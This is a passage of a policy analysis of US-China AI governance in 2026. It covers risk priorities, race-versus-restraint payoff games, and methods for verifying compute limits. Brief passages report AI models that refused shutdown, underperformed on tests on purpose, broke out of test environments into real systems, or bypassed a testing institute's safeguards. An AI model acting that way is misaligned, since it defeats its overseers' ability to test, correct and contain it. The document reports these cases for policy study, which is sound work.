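In August 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that the US government planned to send letters asking the other signatories of a joint declaration on AI not to join mechanisms that conflicted with American initiatives. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China firmly opposed attempts to divide countries into camps over AI, according to 24 Chasa. If Washington sends the letters, Chinese officials will have better evidence that it wants to keep China out of making the rules for AI.

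This rivalry did not stop the two governments from agreeing to the AI dialogue in September, two months after the Shanghai signing. It is more likely to hinder agreement on shared standards. On 23 October Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That request follows from the suspicion of containment, because a country that helps write the rules has less to fear from them. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, so Washington is unlikely to help write global rules.

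Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, suggests a smaller aim in *中美AI博弈*. The two powers would avoid turning technical and safety standards into weapons for rival camps. Washington could agree to this without accepting any global regulation, for example by promising not to use the results of a shared safety test as grounds for an import ban. An American administration might refuse even that, since it would have good reason to keep out a model that fails a serious safety test.

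### Whether distrust is a separate cause

Distrust could simply be another name for the other disputes. Most of Xiao's examples of growing mistrust in 2026 concern technology, including the quarrel over distillation and Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. One of her remedies is to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If that worked, the restrictions would have been the cause, and "distrust" would add nothing to the explanation.

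The sale of H200 chips suggests that distrust has some effect of its own. Washington relaxed a control, but Chinese fears of tampering made the concession a new source of suspicion. The case is not conclusive, because Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers and could have used the fear of tampering as an excuse.

The incident channel gives a better reason to treat general distrust as a separate barrier. If an AI agent from an American company were damaging Chinese power stations and Washington called to say it was an accident, Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether to believe the call. Xiao warns that under distrust, a government could mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A settlement over Taiwan or chips would make the call easier to believe, but Beijing would still have only Washington's word, so the channel could exist at level 2 and still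 fail the first time someone used it.

The containment suspicion depends much more on American technology policy than on Taiwan. Wang Yong, a professor at Peking University, told China Review News Agency that mutual trust would be hard to form if Washington discussed safety while containing China's AI on every front. He also thought a dialogue with minimum safety guardrails could help stabilise relations. Easing the chip controls would remove the best evidence for the suspicion but probably wouldn't end it. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press. An American government that believes this has a reason to want China behind, even if it lifts every control.

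## Different views of the risk and the wish to stay ahead

Washington and Beijing may lack a substantive agreement on AI risk because neither wants one enough to hold back on AI, even if it trusted the other to do the same. They may worry about different dangers, so each finds the other's proposals irrelevant. Or they may fear the same dangers but believe that whoever slows down will lose.

If this is right, talks should follow frightening new AI capabilities or accidents, while lower tension over Taiwan or looser chip controls should make little difference. The two governments should also find it easiest to agree on dangers from third parties, such as criminals and terrorists, because neither country would fall behind in AI by stopping them.

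### What Beijing counts as dangerous

China's most detailed official list of AI dangers is its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and has issued a new version every September since 2024. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it to judge companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

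Loss of human control has become more prominent with each version. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, The Straits Times reports. A year later it added a principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the 2025 version was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily.

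The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may outrun human foresight and control. Drawing on industry reports, the committee also describes unnamed models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. The committee treated some risks as distant possibilities in 2024 but now treats them as problems for today's engineers.

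The framework also covers dangers that Americans would not usually count as AI safety. In the 2025 version, the committee worried that AI would change traditional views on employment, fertility and education and disturb the "traditional social order", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The 2026 version lists illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity, all of which are missing from American documents, according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. Its writer concludes that Washington fears technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears it escaping the order of state and society. TC260 plainly fears both, but the difference in emphasis is a real difficulty for negotiators. If a Chinese official proposed joint work against AI-generated "illegal information", his American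 counterpart would probably call it censorship.

TC260 lists the use of export controls by some countries to cut others off from chips and software as a supply chain risk. Beijing's official definition of AI safety risks therefore includes the chip controls.

Despite these warnings, the committee names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. Xi (2026) used the same order in his July address in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He started with openness and growth, then turned to risk and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He hoped that the "fine steed of AI" would gallop "with both speed and stability".

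### What Washington counts as dangerous

Trump signed two AI documents in June 2026. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is almost entirely about computer security. It directs agencies to defend government networks, find and repair software flaws, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control.

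The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for examining new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

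This would make an exchange of testing practice at level 3 harder than Bessent's November speech suggested, though he presumably knows how the scheme works because his department, the Treasury, helps run it. The test is classified, and the NSA is unlikely to show a rival how it measures a model's ability to break into computers. American officials could more easily share tests for other dangers, which the order does not cover.

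In the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. He also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", made commanders responsible for their use, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons.

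Specialists disagree about how cautious the order and the memorandum are. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious, "custodial" stance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from caution to speed. The order supports Klare's reading because it gives the government a closer look at dangerous models. The memorandum is more mixed, because Trump set deadlines for testing methods and risk management as well as for faster buying. But he also blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy, so the Small Wars Journal seems more accurate about his priorities on military AI.

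In the memorandum, Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and he forbade any company to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The memorandum is therefore partly about keeping AI under the president's control rather than a supplier's. Xi's "human control" refers to people's control over machines, so both presidents could sign a statement on control and mean different things by it.

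### Where the two lists overlap

Neither government has published a numbered ranking of AI dangers, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they write about most and what they act on.

| Danger | China | United States, June 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Cyberattacks; knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | The main concern of the order, for cyberattacks only |
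| Loss of human control | A guiding principle since 2025 | Not in the order; the memorandum requires "controllable" systems |
| Military accidents | Warnings at the United Nations about miscalculation and an arms race | Commanders stay responsible while the armed forces adopt AI faster |
| Social and political stability | Jobs, social order, state ideology | No equivalent; the memorandum forbids AI that censors speech |
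| The other country | Export controls; American models that could attack Chinese infrastructure | Theft and distillation of American models; rivals' military AI |

Cyberattacks are the clearest overlap. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. An American official with the same worry could have a useful discussion with her even if they disagreed about ideology.

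Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". He is well placed to judge because he works with specialists in both countries. But he was describing experts, and governments act on their priorities. Both governments could accept that loss of control is possible and still reach no agreement if one considers it urgent and the other thinks it can wait.

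The last row of the table is the most awkward because both governments fear the same models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. American officials worry that Chinese military or intelligence users will get hold of those models. Each government mainly fears what the other might do with them, which gives both a reason to compete as well as to talk.

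Differences in definition could also hinder the incident channel. In his June memorandum, Trump defined AI incident response as dealing with degraded performance or data loss in AI systems, whether from malfunction or attack. That might not cover an AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, since the agent could be working perfectly and losing no data of its own. TC260, by contrast, lists autonomous attacks by AI agents as a separate danger. Trump's definition applies only to the memorandum, but the September texts contain no other definition.

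### The race as a game

Even governments that agree on the dangers may not act on them, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Suppose each country either races, building more capable AI as fast as it can, or holds back, accepting limits on development. The table below illustrates the problem with invented scores. Higher is better, and the American score comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
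|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer joint restraint (3 each) to a joint race (2 each). But the United States scores higher by racing whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking alone does not help, because a country that believes its rival's promise to hold back still does better by racing.

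This table leaves out accidents. Suppose that whenever either country races, there is some chance of a disaster that hurts both, such as an AI system that escapes control and shuts down power grids. Call the expected damage to each country *d* and subtract it from every outcome except joint restraint. If *d* is 2, the scores become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
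| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now a country that races alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint, so each will hold back if it expects the other to. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, because holding back alone scores −1 and racing together scores 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare.

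In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) for holding back and 2*p* for racing, so a country should hold back if *p* is more than one half. More generally, the threshold is 1/*d*, where *d* is the expected damage. If *d* is 4, a country should hold back when it sees a better than one-in-four chance that its rival will too. If *d* is 1 or less, no probability is high enough, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

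Talks can therefore help in two ways. In a stag hunt, officials can persuade each other that they intend to hold back, which raises *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, experts can show each other evidence that racing is more dangerous than they thought, which raises *d* and may change which game they are in. A meeting where each side describes what its own models did in testing might do more good than one where diplomats exchange assurances.

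Assurances are weak evidence of a government's intentions, even in a stag hunt. In the second table, a country that secretly plans to race scores 2 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise restraint. A sacrifice at home, such as delaying the release of a powerful model, would be better evidence.

To avoid a race, both governments have to believe that racing is dangerous enough, which means *d* must be high enough for each of them. If Beijing puts *d* at 2 but Washington puts it at one half, Washington will race whatever China does. Beijing, expecting this, will race too, despite being more afraid of the result. A disagreement about the risk can keep a race going even if only one government wants it.

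Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hold back as long as the other does and resume racing if the other cheats. But the threat to resume racing does little to deter cheating if the first country to cheat gains a lead that its rival can never close. An American government that seeks an "enduring" advantage evidently thinks such a lead is possible.

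A more basic objection to both tables is that they assume joint restraint is better for each country than a joint race. China is behind, so a freeze could leave it behind for good. Trump may prefer a race because he expects to win it. If both governments prefer a race, neither wants an agreement. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and no amount of trust or inspection would resolve it.

This applies mainly to limits on development at level 4. Keeping a dangerous model out of terrorists' hands, or warning a rival about an accident, barely slows a country's own AI development, and the country benefits even if its rival doesn't do the same. Strict controls on who can obtain a model are an exception, since they would hurt China's open-weight developers more than their American rivals.

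### Did the models and incidents of 2026 bring about talks?

The timing of events in 2026 suggests that growing evidence of AI risk may have helped bring the two governments to talks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a new level of skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which became an important case in Washington's debate about cyber risk, according to Fudan University. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed to launch talks on AI. That summer, AI agents from American companies broke out of tests and into outside systems, and a Chinese model bypassed the safeguards of a British testing institute. In September, the two presidents agreed to set up the incident channel.

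Calm over Taiwan and looser chip controls explain this timing less well. By May the trade truce had lasted about six months, the H200 decision was five months old and the arms package had been on hold since January. None of these had produced an agreement on AI talks before Mythos appeared.

But the presidents made all these agreements at or around summits, which they had scheduled for reasons other than AI. Trump had planned his trip to Beijing before Mythos appeared. Alarm over new models may have put AI on the agenda, but calm in the rest of the relationship made the meeting possible. The decision to hold talks dates from May, so the summer incidents came too late to explain it. The incidents better explain the incident channel, since governments that have just watched AI agents attack outside systems have an obvious use for one.

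The prediction fits earlier years only partly. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT made the power of new AI systems obvious to the public. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a model that rivalled leading American systems at a much lower reported cost, and no official AI talks followed for well over a year. Americans mostly saw DeepSeek's model as a sign that China was catching up. A new capability seems to encourage talks when it looks dangerous to both countries, and racing when it looks like the other side's gain.

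Fear of what new AI models could do preceded both a US agreement to talk to China and a new US attempt to keep the technology from it. On 12 June 2026, four weeks after the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls that covered all foreigners. Fudan University, citing Reuters, writes that the department feared military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would acquire them. Anthropic disabled access worldwide while it consulted the department.

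There is less support for the prediction that agreements will focus on threats from third parties. Neither September text mentions criminals or terrorists. The 2024 pledge concerns the two countries' own nuclear weapons, and the understanding Bessent described in November concerns their own armed forces. The incident channel could cover an attack by a criminal group, but it is most often discussed as a way to handle an accident caused by an American or Chinese company.

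Military accidents may be easier to discuss than the race argument implies, because both governments would lose from a war that neither intended. China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments in September to approach military AI cautiously and avoid strategic miscalculation, according to The Straits Times. Fudan University's centre similarly warns that armed forces that trust an AI system too much could mistake a local clash for a deliberate signal, and that military AI has no crisis communication like that for nuclear weapons. The agreements so far show that the two countries can talk about accidents, but they leave each country free to build whatever it likes, so they don't show that either is willing to limit what it builds.

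### Human control without slowing down

Both governments now say that people should stay in control of AI, which weakens the claim that they see the danger too differently to cooperate. Chinese officials have said it more often and in more detail. The day after the foreign ministry accused American AI leaders of fearmongering, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that Beijing gives equal weight to development and security. In May China also told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and it is drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard.

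Chinese leaders have warned about the race itself. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that one of the country's seven top officials criticised unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, and that later that year an expert at a leading Chinese security think tank warned of both human loss of control over AI and strategic misjudgment between great powers. Beijing evidently understands the problem described in the payoff tables.

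Beijing has not offered to slow down, however. Rules for AI agents make products safer without limiting how capable the next model can be, and TC260 still puts innovation first. Beijing is less blunt than Trump, who says he will not slow down. But when American executives proposed a slower pace in September, Chinese officials called for global governance instead of taking up the idea.

Trump's actions in May are better evidence of the American view than his slogans. On 21 May, six days after he left Beijing, he called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order on AI security. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The order described a voluntary scheme in which American companies would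 let their own government look at new models. If Trump thought even this might endanger the country's lead, a binding limit agreed with China would have seemed far worse to him.

Trump signed a version less than two weeks later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical, while Fudan University's centre says that early drafts contained longer and stricter reviews. Either way, Trump accepted some government testing once he was satisfied that it would not hold American companies back. Washington may therefore be open to exchanging some safety practices with China at level 3, provided that they do not delay American companies much. There is much less room for agreement at level 4, where the aim is often to slow development.

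Not everyone in the American AI industry wants to stay ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that progress in AI "should be slower", ETV Bharat reports. His company and Anthropic build many of the models that Beijing fears. They could slow down without waiting for a treaty, but each would then risk losing ground to its American competitors, just as the United States would risk losing ground to China if it slowed down alone.

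## The difficulty of verifying an agreement

A government that wanted to slow its AI industry would need to know whether its rival had slowed down too. Today neither the United States nor China could find out with much confidence. If verification is the deeper barrier, the two governments could not agree to strict limits on AI even if both wanted them, because each would be risking its security by trusting the other to comply.

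Cold War arms control gives the claim some support. Belfield (2025) recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for years. When Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, they monitored each other from outside, with satellites, aircraft, seismographs and spies. An AI agreement would be harder to verify this way, because a satellite photograph can show a missile silo but not what a data centre is computing.

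### What each level needs checked

Regular meetings at level 1 need no verification, since each side can see whether the other turned up.

Level 2 declarations are often impossible to verify, but governments sign them anyway. Biden and Xi made their 2024 pledge even though no inspector could establish that AI has no part in a country's decisions about nuclear weapons. A country that receives an incident notification can partly verify it by looking for the AI agent in its own networks, even if it cannot check the sender's motives. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the September 2026 arrangements have no verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other better.

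At level 3, the need for verification depends on what the two sides share. They could compare how they organise their tests without verifying anything. If they exchange results, each needs to know that the other tested the same model it released and reported the results honestly. Sharing the tests themselves is also risky because, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a test of whether a model can attack computers could also help train a model to attack them.

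Level 4 is much more demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is and follows the rules, and that the country is not doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weaker check.

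### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors could start with the chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Each country would declare its AI chips and where it keeps them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any left the building. They could also follow samples of new chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. These checks would catch a company that moved declared chips to a secret site, but not one that had never declared its chips. Inspections need no new technology and could start as soon as both governments let the inspectors in.

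Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places could narrow its location to a region. But anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the servers and make the chip appear to be there. Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

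Electricity use and heat can reveal undeclared data centres. Data centres already meter their power, and infrared cameras can detect their heat. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 proposed methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers power monitoring ready for detecting large computing sites. But power monitoring cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other evidence, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. An owner could also hide a data centre's consumption inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

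### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that answers customers' questions with an old one. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model by examining power use, network traffic and chip activity. But the operators were not trying to evade detection, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. The software also becomes less accurate when operators spread a training run over several cloud providers.

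Inspectors could instead repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on computers they trusted and check whether they got roughly the same model. This would expose a false account of a declared training run, though a developer might still forge records that pass. Rerunning declared work also would not detect chips used secretly for something else.

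Inspectors could look for that hidden work by attaching devices to the cables between chips and comparing samples of the traffic with what the developer declared. The most thorough version would require changing the networking hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines such devices with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's success. It also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

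Another option is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

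The most ambitious proposals put a meter in the chip. One design that Ansari reviews uses 10,000 small security circuits, which together take up less than 1% of an H100, to count down an allowance of authorised computing. Nvidia's chips already have counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist a government that wants to falsify their readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

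### People who report violations

Hiding a large violation would require many people to keep quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 with its Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. The two governments could promise legal protection and rewards to employees who reported a violation to inspectors. Employees would need to see some of their employer's declarations to recognise a lie. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence anyone.

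Whistleblowing requires no new technology and could uncover almost any kind of cheating, including tampering with other verification methods. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small team it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and such teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer or an American with a security clearance might also reasonably doubt any promise of protection for reporting a state project to the other country's inspectors. Each country's spies would probably keep looking for violations too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

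### Could a country hide a large training run?

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of this capacity. In 90 days, one chip would perform:

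0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,500 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling around it roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, nearly as much as 40,000 American homes. The table shows how these numbers change with the size of the run, the time it takes and the number of sites.

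| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | 3,250 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,500 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations in 360 days | 8,100 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at seven sites | 4,600 per site | 6.5 MW per site |
| 10²⁷ operations in 90 days | 325,000 | 455 MW |

A 45-megawatt site would be hard to hide from a country with good satellites, because it needs a large power supply and gives off that energy as heat. But it would be easy to mistake for an ordinary data centre. Malaysia added three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, enough for more than 60 sites of that size, and most of them could be doing ordinary work.

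A patient cheater could use a quarter of the chips for a year. The training run could also be split among seven sites, each small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. This would take more chips or more time than the table shows, because long-distance connections slow training. Scher and Thiergart warn that techniques for training across several sites are improving, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

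A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be far easier to enforce, since few buildings draw 455 megawatts. It would still affect the leading companies, which were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips per model by early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. However, developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit would prevent less each year. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to prepare for a given capability, but could not hold it back forever.

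The count would also have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 32,500 chips in the example are about 2% of that, so inspectors who lost track of one in 50 of that year's chips could miss the entire run.

Smuggled chips would make such a gap likely from the start. Declaring them would expose a Chinese company's suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so the company would probably not report them unless Washington offered an amnesty.

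Chips made in China are a bigger problem for the count. To include them, American inspectors would have to see the production records of SMIC and its customers, such as Huawei. Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would use those records to tighten its export controls. The controls help verification by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade. But they also encourage China to make its own chips. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers supply nearly everyone is ending, possibly before the best verification methods are ready.

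### Checking without giving away secrets

The evidence that would prove a developer kept the rules is often what it most wants to hide. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the code, the data and the model's weights, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The same conflict arose in the 1990s when, as Belfield notes, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

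One technical answer is confidential computing, a security feature on some recent chips. A Chinese developer could supply an encrypted model and an American inspector an encrypted test. Both would approve the program that combines them, and the chip would release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for rival governments to rely on. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke another Intel security product, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies have far greater resources.

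A shared data centre may be safer. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected country would control the doors and cables, so that only the agreed results could leave. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes such a centre together with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Washington and Beijing have not built one. In an inspection, the United States probably has more to lose by exposing its models, and China by revealing how many chips it has and where it got them.

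### The dispute over the H20

In 2025 Beijing showed how alarming it finds location checks. American lawmakers had proposed putting location tracking in advanced chips for export, apparently through a bill called the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks (hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip) in the H20. Washington had lifted its ban on selling the H20 to China only about two weeks earlier, according to Tang's Associated Press report *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

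In the statement TRT World quotes, the regulator cited the lawmakers' demands and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied this. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025), rejected such features altogether in NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

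Neither side's statement settles whether the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator relied on what Americans had said, and the quoted passage cites no test of the chip, while Nvidia wanted to sell the chip. Beijing may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, as with its later fears about the H200.

Beijing would have reason to worry about tracking even if this accusation were false. A chip that can prove its location must hold a secret key and answer messages from outside, and its owner cannot easily confirm that it does nothing else. Some verification proposals would also make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. If Washington controlled the licences, it could shut down Chinese data centres during a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

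The H20 dispute is weaker evidence about how Beijing would respond to a treaty, because American lawmakers wanted to track chips in China without letting China track any in the United States. Under a treaty, both countries would accept the same checks, as they do for chemical weapons. The two governments could also leave the chips unmodified and use external monitoring devices that both had designed and examined. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. But close monitoring might require millions of them, and each would put a sensor approved by a foreign government inside a sensitive building.

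### How well the record fits

If verification is the deeper barrier, we would expect the two governments to agree easily to declarations but never to follow them with limits, even if tensions over Taiwan eased or chip sales became freer. The record fits this so far. None of the existing agreements (the nuclear pledge, the incident channel and the understanding on military AI) contains anything an inspector could count. Washington held back arms from Taiwan throughout 2026 and licensed sales of the H200, but no limit on AI followed.

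The military understanding is probably the hardest of these to make verifiable. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Even if an inspector confirmed that a drone waited for human approval before every strike, its owner could change the software after the inspector left.

The record is weak evidence, however, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit that a lack of inspectors could have blocked. If both preferred to race, they would have made the same agreements. The difficulty of verification also does little to explain why level 3 has made so little progress, since specialists could compare testing methods without inspecting anything. A better test would be to propose a limit that is easy to check, such as a ban on new AI data centres above a very large size. If the two governments refused that as well,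 verification would not be the main obstacle to an agreement.

### Whether weak methods are the cause or the result

Verification may be weak because nobody has needed it yet. A government that expected never to sign a treaty would not pay for the research. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading approach to secure monitoring hardware, with $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related work. The 32,500 chips in the example would cost nearly $1 billion at the $30,000 a chip they assume. The 2024 grants were less than half of 1% of that.

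Nuclear testing offers a precedent for both sides of this argument. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because Americans doubted that they could verify it. Once relations improved, the two governments let scientists from each country measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. These measurements, made in 1988 as the Joint Verification Experiment, helped to settle the doubts. Amodo cites this work as a model for AI.

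Governments with enough will could also start verifying an agreement before the research is finished. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies this idea very bluntly. If inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors then make sure they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but it would be very expensive for companies that had spent billions on the chips.

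Some people outside the two governments want work on verification to begin. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In September, 22 political leaders called on the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards, but the United States and China did not sign, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, considers how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust.

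But even with money and goodwill, the missing tools would take years to develop and install. If a frightening accident persuaded both governments to accept limits in 2027, and they began work on secure chip meters that year, the estimate Ansari cites implies that the meters would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest. Until then, each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, switch off many of its chips, or accept a serious risk that the other was cheating. The deadlock is probably a large part of why verification is so weak today, but verification would remain weak for several years after the deadlock ended.

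## What would have to change for each level of agreement

Better inspection methods matter only for the highest level of agreement. With today's technology, Washington and Beijing could build a working incident channel and compare their safety tests without settling the dispute over Taiwan or lifting the chip controls. Neither the channel nor the comparison is easy, though, because each requires the two governments to change something at home first.

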